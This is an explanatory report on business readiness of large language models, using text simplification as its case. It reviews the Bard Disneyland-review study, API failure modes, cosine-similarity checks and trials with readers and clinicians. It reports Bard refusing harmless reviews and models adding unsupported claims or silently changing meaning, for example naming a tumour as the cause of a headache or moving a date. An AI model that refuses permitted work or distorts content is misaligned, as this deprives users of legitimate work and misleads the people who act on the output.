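# Are Large Language Models Ready for Business Use? The Evidence from Text Simplification

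## What text simplification is and what readiness means

Text simplification means rewriting a text to make it easier to read without changing its meaning. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) lists education, accessibility and second-language learning as uses. Companies can also use it for policy wordings, letters to customers, technical notices, and customer reviews too numerous for any employee to read.

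Most text simplification now uses large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text in response to a written request (the prompt). In the contest that Alva-Manchego and colleagues describe, 20 teams submitted 48 sets of results, 28 of which came from prompting a model. A company can therefore ask a general-purpose model for plainer wording and skip years of specialised development, but that doesn't mean it should rely on the output.

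A home insurance policy might say, "The insurer shall not be liable for loss arising from escape of water unless the insured gives written notice within thirty days of discovering the damage." A good simplification would be, "We will not pay for damage from leaking water unless you tell us in writing within 30 days of finding the damage." This version uses easier words but keeps everything that binds the customer, including the need for written notice, the deadline and the day from which the deadline is counted.

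"Report water damage promptly" is a fair summary of the same clause, but it omits the deadline, so a customer who relied on it might phone on day 40 and lose the claim. An explanation would add information, for instance that "escape of water" covers burst pipes and leaking washing machines but not a flooding river. Ardila and Kakarmath (2025) make the same distinction in *Making complex text understandable*: summarising may drop information, explaining often adds it, and simplifying should do neither.

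Prompts written for models reflect the difference between summarising and simplifying. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025), an entry to a contest in simplifying scientific papers, includes a summarising prompt with an instruction to omit minor details unless they are crucial, and a simplifying prompt with an instruction to rewrite the whole document without adding information.

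Real simplifications are rarely this pure. The biomedical passage that Ardila and Kakarmath chose to demonstrate their system gains definitions of "emphysema" and "fibrosis", which count as explanation under their own test. Other systems remove information on purpose. The prompt in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) instructs the model to write plain-language summaries of medical reviews, deleting bracketed statistics but keeping the counts of studies and participants. One of its worked examples deletes a risk ratio of 0.20, which means that one group had a fifth of the other group's risk. Unless the sentence gives that figure elsewhere, the reader no longer learns how large the effect was. Another example changes "difficult or painful sexual intercourse" to "pain during sex", which omits the difficulty.

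The team left these details out on purpose because it judged that its readers could do without them. So nobody can count the errors in a set of simplified texts until the operator (the organisation that builds a model into its own product or process) has decided what must stay and what can be cut. Leaving out a confidence interval, for example, is good simplification in a leaflet for patients but an error in a briefing for doctors.

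### How a company uses a model

Employees can paste text into a chat window, but a company with thousands of texts will write a program to do the work. This usually takes four steps.

1. The program takes a source, meaning the original text, and joins it to a prompt. The prompt can be one word. Mboli, Marko and Yemson (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Ready for Business Integration?*, tested Google's Bard chatbot with "Simplify:" followed by a customer review. It can also run to a page of rules and examples, like the medical prompt above.
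2. The program sends both to the provider's application programming interface (API), the entrance that the provider keeps for software. The request carries a key that identifies the paying customer, the name of the model and often a limit on the length of the answer.
3. The provider's computers run the model and send back a small packet of data. It holds a status number and, if all went well, the text with a few labels. One label in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives the reason why the text ended: the model finished, it hit the length limit, or it declined.
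4. The program takes the text out of the packet and passes it on, either to a person such as an editor or to another program, such as a website or a system that sorts complaints.

The workflow consists of the input, the request, any checks, any human review and the company's use of the output. A use is unattended if no person looks at the output before it takes effect.

### One review and four failures

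A visitor to Disneyland wrote, "Only thing was that it was extremely busy from Christmas day onwards." Mboli and colleagues asked Google's Bard (now Gemini) to simplify this sentence. A company could do the same with a current model so that a second program could sort the simplified versions by date and subject of complaint.

A request failure occurs when a request doesn't get through or no answer comes back. It has nothing to do with how well the model writes. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists the common causes with their status numbers: a bad or expired key (401), too many requests (429), a fault on the provider's side (500), a timeout (504) and an overloaded service (529). A program can detect these failures automatically. By default, Anthropic's software library retries temporary failures twice before raising an error that the program has to handle; it raises other errors immediately.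 Retrying won't help if the customer has run out of prepaid credit, which OpenAI's *Error codes* gives as another possible cause of a 429.

A success code does not guarantee a complete answer. When a provider sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, the connection can break after the code has arrived. The way an operator connects to a model can also make failures harder to recognize. In the Bard study, the failure message was a line of text, "Unable to get response", with advice to check the login cookies, and the study's table of replies lists it beside the simplified reviews.

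A refusal occurs when a request gets through but the model declines it or the provider's content filter blocks it. Even harmless text can be refused. When given a review that called the park hot, expensive and crowded and named the children's favourite rides, Bard replied that it was only a language model and could not process the request. Whether a program detects a refusal depends on the provider. Under Google's *Safety settings*, a block by the filter returns an error with status 400, which a program that checks for errors will detect. Anthropic returns a refusal by its safety classifiers with status 200, the code for success, and puts the word "refusal" in the label for why the text ended. A program that reads only the status code will continue with little or no text. A refusal that the model writes as an ordinary sentence, as Bard did, may carry no label at all, in which case the sorting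 program will treat "I'm not programmed to assist with that" as a short customer review.

Bard responded to the Christmas sentence with four alternative versions, a paragraph on which would suit a formal review and which a chat with a friend, and an offer of further help. A person could pick one version, but the sorting program needs a single sentence and cannot use this reply as it stands, so it counts as a format error. Answers cut off by the length limit are also format errors.

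Software can detect a format error only if the operator has specified a format and the software checks answers against it. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the operator defines the fields an answer must have, and the model's answer has to fit them unless the model refuses or reaches its length limit. This prevents most format errors, but a field for "simplified text" still accepts any text, including one that opens with "Sure, here is a simplified version".

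Even when the request succeeds and the model answers, the output can be wrong. Suppose the program stores the first of Bard's four versions, "It was very busy after Christmas." The sentence is short and fluent, but the visitor's complaint began with Christmas Day. Three of the four versions make this mistake, and all four drop "only thing was", which shows that the visitor was otherwise content. Mboli and colleagues count the reply as correct, and it is for a manager who wants the gist, but for someone planning staffing on 25 December it is a hidden error. A hidden error is a fluent output that adds, drops or changes meaning with no outward sign.

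Programs don't detect hidden errors by themselves, because the status code indicates success, the label shows a normal ending and the format is correct. OpenAI warns that output in the right structure "can still contain mistakes", and that a model may invent content to fill the required fields when the input is unrelated to them. The best-known hidden error is hallucination, which means anything in the output that the source does not support. An omission, such as losing "in writing" from the insurance clause, can do as much harm. Researchers divide these errors into much finer categories.

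A person or a second program has to compare the simplified text with the source. This is possible because a company that asks a model to simplify a clause still has the original, whereas it would have nothing to compare a market forecast with. Simplification is therefore a useful task for gathering evidence about language models in business.

### Readiness for a process

It is more useful to ask whether a model is ready for a particular process than whether it is ready for business in general. A model is ready for a process when there is good evidence that it does what the process requires, at a risk that the business accepts.

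The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also considers intended use and risk in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Following an international quality standard, the framework defines validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk. That depends on each organisation's risk tolerance, which is its willingness to bear risk in pursuit of its aims.

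Readiness depends heavily on the process in which a model is used. Suppose one output in a hundred contains a hidden error. A theme park that simplifies 40,000 reviews gets 400 wrong ones, but its monthly totals will barely change unless the errors all lean the same way, as the Christmas versions do. An insurer that simplifies a hundred policy clauses gets only one wrong, but that clause goes to every customer who holds the policy, and some of them will act on it. The same model may therefore be ready for the park but not for the insurer. It may be ready for the insurer too if a lawyer reads each clause before it goes out.

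This definition allows some errors, since a zero-error standard would rule out human writers too. A copywriter can also leave out a phrase like "in writing". NIST wants some human baseline for systems meant to replace human work, but acknowledges that one is hard to set because machines do the tasks differently. In many companies, the realistic alternative to a machine's plain version is no plain version, so the relevant comparison is with the original text, which some customers give up on reading.

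### Three views

People who agree on all of this can still advise a company differently. Their advice falls roughly into three positions.

Some people want general-purpose models kept out of automated processes until companies have tested them much more rigorously, because a wrong output can pass from one program to the next when nobody is there to stop it. Mboli and colleagues are the clearest example, though their position is mild. They call their results promising, but warn that hallucination in such a process could be catastrophic and urge businesses to experiment further before deployment.

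Supporters of deployment think the models already help readers enough to justify release, and that developers should watch for the remaining errors rather than delay. This view is typical of the companies that build the models, such as Google. Ardila and Kakarmath of Google announced a study of 4,563 readers and launched a Simplify feature in the Google app for iOS on the same day, while acknowledging that errors remain possible.

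Standards bodies and risk managers tend to argue that readiness must be judged by testing the whole workflow, not the model alone, because the prompt, the checks, the reviewer and the use of the output all change the risk. NIST, a typical example, wants the decision to deploy a system to rest on an assessment of it in context, with risks and costs weighed against benefits.

This report groups the positions for convenience. The people and organizations that hold them do not use this grouping, and they seldom answer one another directly. Mboli and colleagues do not cite NIST, Ardila and Kakarmath do not mention the Bard study, and NIST wrote its framework for AI systems of every kind. The positions also overlap, since nobody in the debate opposes testing. Much of the disagreement is about facts that evaluations can measure, above all how often a simplified text is wrong and how many of the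 wrong ones a company can catch before a customer reads them.

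## The case for holding back: Bard and the Disneyland reviews

Mboli and colleagues wanted to find out whether a business could give a chatbot a routine writing task and use the output. They took 42,654 visitor reviews of Disneyland parks in different countries and had a program send them to Google's Bard. The program put "Simplify:" in front of each review, stored the reply and waited 60 seconds before sending the next. It gave no other instructions, so it did not specify a length or format or rule out greetings, alternatives or added facts.

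The program processed 3,324 reviews, or 7.79% of the set. Mboli and colleagues judged 2,493 of the replies "somewhat reasonable". Another 827 were response errors, and Bard refused in the remaining four cases. That is roughly one failure for every three successes, and few companies would run a process with that record unsupervised.

Mboli and colleagues published their paper in 2025 and call the system Google Gemini, but they apparently collected its replies in 2023, when it was still Bard. An earlier conference version, *Generative AI Adoption*, is subtitled "How ready is Google BARD for Business Applications", and its abstract describes the same 42,654 reviews and the same prompt but gives no percentages. Google announced the new name on 8 February 2024 in *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024). (Mboli and colleagues misdate the change to "December 2013", about ten years before Google launched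 Bard.) The counts therefore describe a chatbot from the first year of such products and don't show the error rates of a model on sale today. Mboli and colleagues' reasoning from the counts depends much less on the date.

### Why a few odd replies could matter

One of the four reviews Bard refused was the harmless complaint about a hot, crowded park, though it simplified many similar reviews. Mboli and colleagues are right to be troubled by this inconsistency. A company can plan around a known limit. If a model declined every review that mentioned an injury, for example, the company could send those reviews to an employee and let the model simplify the rest. It can't make such a rule when the model simplifies one complaint and refuses a similar one.

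A refusal is easy to spot. But if Bard treats similar reviews differently for no apparent reason, the replies that look fine may also be inconsistent, with one simplified review keeping the complaint about queues and another losing it. The visible failures would then be a sign of a larger number of hidden ones.

Automation makes both kinds of error worse. An employee who gets a refusal will try again, but an unattended program will store it as one more review. If the theme park then counts complaints to set its staffing, the refusal counts as a review with no complaint, and a simplification with the wrong date puts a complaint in the wrong week. The manager sees only a bar chart of the results and has no reason to look up the original review.

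This argument would hold even if only one reply in a thousand went wrong, provided that nobody could predict which one and nobody was checking. The study's totals look much more alarming, because a quarter of all calls failed. Whether that failure rate reflects the model's performance depends on where the 827 errors came from.

### Where the 827 errors came from

The "Unable to get response" message that Mboli and colleagues print as the response error begins with a fragment of computer code and ends with advice to check the login cookies. Login cookies are small pieces of data that a website stores in a browser to show that the user has logged in. Such advice comes from the software that connects a program to a website. A language model that had received a Disneyland review would not be expected to produce it.

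The wording matches that of bardapi, an unofficial package (ready-made code that programmers can add to their own). In a forum thread from the period, *Connection with Bardapi does not work when deployed on Streamlit*, a user of the package posted an error with the same closing words. The package's list of common problems, *README FAQ*, shows a nearly identical message with a slightly different ending. Mboli and colleagues do not name the software they used, so the identification is an inference. It is a fairly safe one because the phrasing is unusual and Google had no official API for Bard at the time, so researchers had few other ways to automate it.

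The package imitated a browser. A user logged in to Bard's website, copied the value of a login cookie from the browser's developer tools and pasted it into a program. The package then sent each question to the website with that cookie, as if a person had typed it, and extracted the answer from the data that came back. *Google Bard API*, the guide to the package, warns that the cookie changes every 15 to 20 minutes, that request limits apply and often change, and that too many requests can get an account temporarily blocked. It tells users to leave intervals between requests, which fits the study's 60-second pause. It also warns that Google may restrict business users' accounts and refers those users to Google's official services. An earlier copy of the guide calls using the package in real-world applications "highly inappropriate".

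So the study appears to have tested Bard's readiness for business through a connection whose maintainer had told businesses not to use it.

The scrap of code in the error message contains the number 8 where a reply from Bard would normally be. In the list of standard error codes that Google (2017) published for its programming interfaces, 8 means that the caller has used up a resource, such as a personal quota, and is the equivalent of the web's "Too Many Requests". The guide to a separate unofficial program for reaching Bard, *Google Bard AI batchexecute implementation in Nim*, shows the same response with the comment "generally rate limit". Nobody outside Google can confirm that Bard's website used the standard list, and the user in the forum thread got the same closing words with the number 9, which stands for a different fault. But all the available explanations concern the account or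 the connection.

The exact cause of the errors is harder to determine. The Nim guide gives Bard's limit as 200 requests an hour, and a program that waits a minute after each reply sends fewer than 60. An hourly limit doesn't explain the errors, although a daily limit might, or one of the changing limits that the bardapi guide describes. Expired cookies don't fully explain them either. The pauses in the run add up to more than 55 hours, and a cookie that lasted 20 minutes would have expired over 160 times in that period. If each expiry had stopped all replies until someone pasted in a new cookie, the run could hardly have reached a 75% success rate without constant attention. Perhaps the cookies lasted longer than the guide suggests, or the errors had more than one cause.

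The errors became more frequent as the run went on, which also suggests a connection problem. An account that sends automated requests day and night becomes more likely to hit a limit or lose its login, while a review does not become harder to simplify because three thousand others came before it. The later reviews may have been more difficult, but that would not explain the messages about cookies. Most of the 25% therefore probably came from connection problems. A few of the errors could still have started with the model or a filter on its answers, if the package printed the same message whenever an answer was missing.

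The low coverage, 7.79%, reflects how long the program ran and how slowly it sent requests. At one 60-second pause per review, the pauses alone would take 29.6 days for all 42,654 reviews. The 3,324 reviews that the program did process account for 2.3 days of pauses. The coverage figure therefore does not show whether Bard could have simplified the other 92%.

Taking the response errors out changes the picture completely.

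| Outcome | Replies | Share of all 3,324 calls | Share of the 2,497 replies without a response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat reasonable" | 2,493 | 75.0% | 99.8% |
| Response error | 827 | 24.9% | left out |
| Refusal | 4 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A supplier could use the last column to advertise a success rate of 99.8%. That figure would be no better founded than a failure rate of 25%, because it assumes that the 2,493 cases counted as successes really were successes.

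### What counted as a success

The three outcomes add up to 3,324, which leaves no category for replies in which Bard simplified the review but got it wrong. Any reply that was neither an error message nor a refusal counted as reasonable, so the tally cannot show how many simplifications were wrong.

Mboli and colleagues print sample replies from the group. Several open with a greeting or an introductory phrase. One includes a placeholder for an image, presumably where Bard's website would have shown a picture. Others offer a choice of versions. All of these are format errors for a program that expects a single simplified review.

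Other Bard users at the time ran into the same behavior. In a test in the Nim guide, the developer asked for a traditional history of Asia in ten words. Bard's reply opened with "Sure", gave a seven-word summary, described it in a paragraph as a "10-word summary" and added five more. A programming tutorial, Packt's *Build an Irreverent News Feed in Python and Bard API*, reports that Bard kept putting a "pre-canned introduction" before its data even after several instructions to leave it out. The tutorial's programmers removed the introduction with a few lines of code.

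The Disneyland study used a bare prompt. A fuller one might have reduced the extra text, but the tutorial suggests that some would have remained. The tutorial also shows that extra text can be easy to remove when it is predictable. An operator who finds greetings in the first fifty replies can strip them from the rest. It is harder to write code that picks the best of four alternative versions, especially if they differ in meaning.

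In the Christmas example, three of Bard's four versions moved the start of the crowds from Christmas Day to after Christmas. Code that strips greetings won't catch this change. Mboli and colleagues still count the reply as a success, so they apparently use "somewhat reasonable" to mean that a reply conveys the gist.

But the paper gives no figure for any stricter standard. To get one, someone would have to decide which details a simplified review must keep, then read the 2,493 replies, or a random sample of them, against the originals. Mboli and colleagues used a mathematical measure of similarity instead.

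### Measuring meaning with cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares two texts numerically. A language model first converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more representing the text. The model has learned from many examples to produce similar lists for texts that people use in similar ways. Each list can be treated as an arrow from zero in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction correspond to texts that the model represents as nearly the same.

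The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For embeddings A and B:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction, the dot product, is found by multiplying each number in A by the matching number in B and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the arrow's squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths means that only direction counts. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 1 means that the arrows point in exactly the same direction.

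Real embeddings contain too many numbers to work through by hand, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a review has the embedding (3, 4) and its simplified version has (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, because 9 + 16 = 25 and the square root of 25 is 5. The similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

What a score of 0.96 means depends on which kinds of difference the embedding registers, and many embeddings barely register the word "not". Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a negated version of the original. People had rated the headline and its paraphrase as almost equivalent, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase scored between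 0.82 and 0.95, and the negated headline between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight of the models scored the negated headline higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

That example is deliberately awkward, so Cao also ran the comparison on a large collection of sentence pairs with human ratings. Among the pairs that people rated closest in meaning, from 0.8 to 1, a sentence scored closer to its partner than to its own negation in 77.25% of cases. The models could partly distinguish negation, but in more than a fifth of cases they scored a sentence as at least as close to its negation as to a good paraphrase. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an odder example, from a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. Two versions that differed only by the words "very well" scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

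This happens because reversing an instruction takes only one or two words, while a faithful rewording may replace nearly all of them. A measure that responds strongly to wording will therefore tend to rate the reversal as closer to the original. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined what happens when companies build this measure into automatic checks. One check, taken from a working system, was supposed to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, using a cosine similarity below 0.60 as the trigger. Frias gave it 56 rewrites with changed meanings, and it caught none of them. One rewrite, which turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an order to administer the drug, scored 0.9608.

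A stricter cutoff would not have fixed that check. The 56 altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so any cutoff that caught most of the altered instructions would also have rejected some faithful rewrites. The check did worst on changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" turning into "should", worse even than on negation. In the insurance clause about water damage, "within thirty days" and "unless you tell us in writing" are details of this kind.

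Frias worked with small sets of sentences, and the result depends on the embedding model. When reversals and paraphrases shared about the same number of words with the original, the two best models gave the paraphrase the higher score in roughly 79 to 90% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Cosine similarity can therefore detect some changes of meaning, but an operator can't assume that a given model does so, or that a cutoff that works on one set of texts will work on another.

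This measure is poorly suited to simplification. A good plain version of a policy clause replaces hard words and breaks up long sentences, which tends to lower the score. Copying the clause unchanged gives a perfect score.

Mboli and colleagues tested their measure before relying on it. They compared text with itself, got a score of practically 1 and described the measure as "99.99% accurate". The formula guarantees a score of 1 in this test, and the missing hundredth of a percent is probably rounding. If B is the same as A, the upper part is the sum of A's squared numbers, and the lower part is A's length multiplied by itself, which is the same sum. For the review with the embedding (3, 4), that gives 25 / 25 = 1. Any other list of numbers would also give 1, unless they were all zero. An "embedding" that only counted how often each letter of the alphabet occurred would therefore pass the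 test, as would one that assigned each text a random list of numbers and reused it the second time.

A test can only validate a measure if a bad measure could fail it. *MeaningBERT*, a measure of meaning preservation from 2023, had to pass two basic checks, scoring identical sentences 100 and unrelated sentences 0. The Bard study ran only the first. The second is harder to pass, but it still omits the cases that matter most in simplification, where the two texts share nearly all their words but tell the reader to do different things. Frias found the same gap in professional software. The test suites of four components that use cosine similarity in this way included no pair of texts with similar wording but opposite meanings.

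The similarity scores can't make up for the missing check on the 2,493 replies, because a simplification that says the opposite of the original can also score high.

### What survives

The refusals remain a valid concern. They came from Bard itself, and the reviews were harmless, so Mboli and colleagues are right that an operator could not have predicted which ones Bard would decline. Four refusals in 2,497 replies are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and later models may behave differently. At the same rate, Bard would have refused about 68 of the full set of 42,654 reviews. A company can tolerate that many if its program recognises them, but the study's own table lists the refusals in the same column as the simplified reviews.

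Their suspicion about hidden errors is also justified, though the visible errors are poor evidence for it. A lost login has no bearing on whether Bard misreads a date. The Christmas reply is better evidence, because the meaning changed and the people running the test let it through. Something similar happened in the forum thread about bardapi. The developer reported that the program "works perfectly" on a home computer and, as proof, pasted in Bard's answer to a question about the largest American state. Bard wrote that Alaska has an area of 586,412 square miles and is "more than two and a half times the size of Texas". A few lines later, it gave the area of Texas as 268,596 square miles, which makes Alaska about 2.2 times as large. The developer was checking whether an answer arrived, and no one who replied in the thread mentioned the mistake.

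One question about geography and one about Christmas crowds show how people miss a hidden error, even with the text in front of them, when they are looking for something else. Two questions are too few to establish an error rate.

The response errors make the third part of the argument, about automation, stronger than Mboli and colleagues made it. The developer in the forum had written the program to show its own warning if the call to Bard failed. When the call did fail, the warning never appeared, because the package returned its error message in place of Bard's answer and the program displayed it as an answer. If the Disneyland study used the same package, this would explain how 827 network errors ended up in a table of simplified reviews. Mboli and colleagues later went through the replies and separated out the errors, but an unattended program that counted complaints would have recorded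 them as complaints about cookies from a quarter of the park's visitors.

That failure had little to do with the quality of Bard's writing, and a better model on the same connection would have failed the same way. It supports the advice to experiment before deployment, since a trial run of a few hundred reviews would have revealed it, but it does not support a general verdict that language models simplify badly. Mboli and colleagues hope that their findings apply to other business tasks, but even for this one they do not measure the main quantity, which is how many of the fluent replies a customer or a manager could safely have acted on.

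## The case for deployment: studies with readers and clinicians

The Bard study did not test whether readers understood the simplified reviews better than the originals. Other researchers have since tested simplified texts this way with thousands of readers, and clinicians and science writers have graded such texts for accuracy. Their results are the best evidence that models already simplify well enough to use.

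### How Google built its simplifier

Mboli and colleagues gave Bard a one-word prompt. The developers of Google's Simplify feature, released in May 2025, instead had a group of models search for a good prompt automatically. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes the search, which repeated four steps.

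1. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast model, simplified a set of 123 short texts using the current prompt.
2. Gemini Ultra scored the readability of each text from 1 to 10. The team had refined this model's instructions against human ratings of 129 pairs of texts.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored fidelity. It split the original into single claims, matched each claim to a passage in the simplified text and listed anything in the simplified text that matched no claim. It then assigned penalty points for the errors it found.
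4. A Gemini 1.5 Pro model used the scores to write a better prompt for the next round.

The penalties ranged from 1 to 4 points.

| Kind of error | Error | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost | A whole claim is missing | 2 |
| Information lost | A claim becomes less specific | 1 |
| Information lost | Nuance or connotation disappears | 2 |
| Information added | A false statement | 4 |
| Information added | An off-topic statement | 1 |
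| Information distorted | A claim becomes factually wrong | 4 |
| Information distorted | A serious loss of fidelity | 3 |
| Information distorted | A minor loss of fidelity | 1 |

The system added up the points for each text and divided by ten. A prompt's score was its average readability minus its average penalty. The search stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores no longer improved. The team then picked one of the best prompts by hand and added four worked examples.

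The team set the weights by its own judgment, and they penalize errors lightly. Two false statements together lower a version's score by 0.8, so a version containing both would outrank a flawless one that scored one point lower on readability. Dropping "in writing" from the insurance clause would probably count as making a claim less specific, which subtracts only a tenth of a readability point. An insurer could copy the method but would need much heavier penalties. The graders were also all Gemini models and may have missed errors that the simplifying model made, so the scores alone could not show that the system worked.

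### What readers understood

Guidroz and colleagues tested the finished system on 31 excerpts from biomedical papers and texts in biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computer science. They wrote two five-option multiple-choice questions about each excerpt, working from the original text. They did not see the simplified versions, so they could not favour details the model had kept.

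The team recruited 4,563 adults through a survey platform and excluded anyone with a background in the subject. It randomly assigned them to read the originals, the simplified versions or both. Only some could look back at the text while answering. They gave 49,582 answers in total.

With the text in view, readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2%. The gain of 3.9 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true gain could be quite small. The gain was largest on excerpts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, at 14.6 points, compared with 5.5 in finance, 3.8 in aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 in law. When readers could not look back at the text, scores fell by up to nine points, but the overall gap between versions remained about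 four points. So simplification seems to have helped people take in the content, not just find the answers on the page.

An overall gain of 3.9 points means one more correct answer in every 26 questions, and one more in every seven for the PubMed texts. Readers of the simplified versions still got more than half the questions wrong. Guidroz and colleagues suspect that paid participants hurried, which would lower scores in every group without making the comparison unfair. A small average gain can be worthwhile for a company with a million readers, because each simplification takes seconds.

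Google has since replaced the Gemini 1.5 models, and supporters can reasonably expect newer ones to do better, but a trial from May 2026 found little sign of a larger benefit to readers. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 803 people online either a brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2, then tested them. Average scores were 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified report, a gain of about 2.4 percentage points. But most participants had a degree, and the group that read the original already scored 80%, which left little room for improvement. The trial also used only one report, so it can't show whether newer models help readers more.

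Comprehension questions can miss errors in a simplified text, as they did with the most successful text in Google's trial, the biomedical passage from Ardila and Kakarmath's demonstration. The original describes a lung disease as "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often. The simplified version describes it as "becoming more common", meaning that more people have it. Accuracy still rose by 38 points on a question about what happens to the lungs of people with the disease, the largest gain for any question in the trial. The passage makes about a dozen claims, too many for two questions to cover.

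On some questions, readers of the simplified text did worse. Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether the model had distorted the content or the drops were due to chance. With roughly 130 readers per version of each question, chance can easily produce a difference of several points. The researchers also do not report how many of the 31 simplified texts contained an error, which an operator would want to know first.

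The Google team tested excerpts that it expected people to find hard. It kept them short because a pilot had suggested that long texts would test people's ability to find the answer rather than their comprehension. The gains tended to be largest on the questions that readers of the originals found hardest, so a company would probably gain less from simplifying text that is already fairly easy, such as visitor reviews. The trial also does not show whether the system would keep a 30-page policy consistent from one clause to the next.

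### Why ratings look better than test scores

Studies that ask readers for their opinion find much larger benefits. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) gave 100 adults in a German radiology waiting area either a conventional brain scan report or a version simplified by GPT-4o, without mentioning AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated the conventional report 2.17 for clarity and structure and 2.83 for tone and trust. They rated the simplified version 4.00 and 4.03.

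The text that readers trusted more contained claims that the conventional report did not support. For example, it gave a tumour as the cause of the patient's headache, although the conventional report had not established the cause. Two experienced radiologists had reviewed the text beforehand. Readers could not notice the problem because each saw only one version.

*Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, a July 2026 article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a University of California, San Francisco, survey of 1,815 volunteers. They reported better comprehension and less anxiety after reading AI versions of three lung screening reports. This survey has a similar limitation. The volunteers read each original before its AI version, so some of the improvement may have come from reading about the same scan twice. Alarifi and colleagues, who gave each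 person only one version, found no difference in anxiety.

Ratings are poor evidence of understanding. In Google's trial, readers' confidence rose in several subjects where their accuracy barely improved, and Guidroz and colleagues warn against substituting one for the other. Ratings still matter to a company, because people who find a letter unpleasant may not finish it.

### What clinicians found in simplified radiology reports

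Clinicians can judge whether the simplified text still matches the original, which lay readers can't. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 38 studies, which covered 12,922 simplified reports and 508 evaluators, of whom 387 were lay people and 121 were clinicians.

Lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 and of the simplified versions at 4.04. Clinicians rated the simplified versions at 4.45 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. GPT-4 scored 4.77 for accuracy and the older GPT-3.5 scored 4.09, which supports the argument that the technology has improved since the first chatbots.

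An average rating can hide a dangerous report, though. If 99 reports average 4.5 and one scores 1, the mean is still 4.47. Error counts are more informative, but fewer than half of the studies provided them. Across 13 studies, Alabed and colleagues estimated that 7.2% of simplified reports contained an error. They estimated that 0.9% contained a clinically significant error, one that could change the apparent diagnosis or its severity.

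The 13 studies found errors in 353 of 7,774 reports, which is 4.5% by simple division. The pooled figure is higher because the statistical method gives small studies more weight than their share of the reports. The 0.9% rate for clinically significant errors comes from only two studies, which found 38 such errors in 4,037 reports. Error rates also depend on what each team counts as an error. But if the 0.9% rate held at a hospital that sent out 100,000 simplified reports a year, about 900 of them would contain a clinically significant error.

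Clinicians had more reservations about releasing the reports than about their accuracy. They rated the reports 3.93 out of 5 for suitability for release and 3.79 for absence of potential harm, although few studies measured either.

The evidence is also narrower than the totals suggest. Half of the studies that used clinicians used three or fewer, and one study, by Bai and colleagues, supplied 6,174 of the 12,922 reports. OpenAI's models appeared in 35 of the 38 studies, so the results are a weak guide to other companies' models. The studies differed so much in their reports, prompts and rating methods that Alabed and colleagues advise caution with all the pooled figures. They searched for studies up to November 2025 and found none that evaluated real-world use.

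### Models against human writers

A 7.2% error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often human writers make errors in their own plain-language versions. The radiology studies mostly compare the model's text with the original report, so they don't provide that baseline. Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025) include a human comparison in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*. They ran a contest in 2023 and 2024 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test their systems on shared tasks.

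The organisers took 40 health questions of the kind the public asks and found ten abstracts, the short summaries of research papers, for each. Competing systems had to rewrite all 400 abstracts sentence by sentence. In 2023, the organisers also obtained four human versions of every abstract, three by members of their team and one by a contracted science writer.

Science-writing experts then graded one abstract per question without knowing which versions came from people. For accuracy, they graded the three sentences most relevant to the question, judging how much of the source each rewritten sentence kept and whether its points matched the source. The organisers converted the grades to a 0-to-100 scale.

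The best system scored 97.65 for accuracy. The human versions averaged 96.21, and only one of the four sets scored higher than the system. The system scored 91.51 for simplicity, below the human average of 93.56. The organisers had built it as a baseline using a version of GPT-3.5, which was already old when they published the results. Supporters of deployment can fairly say that a model matched trained writers on accuracy several years ago.

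"Matched" is a better word than "beat" because the accuracy lead of 1.44 points, on about 120 sentences, is equivalent to fewer than two sentences changing from completely wrong to completely right.

In 2024, graders assessed every sentence of all 400 abstracts but had no human versions for comparison. The most accurate of the 19 entries scored 97.72 for accuracy but only 48.81 for simplicity. A system can stay accurate by changing very little, but that doesn't help a reader who couldn't follow the original. The best all-round entry used GPT-4o and scored 93.07 for accuracy and 92.32 for simplicity, so a system can make text readable with only a small loss of accuracy.

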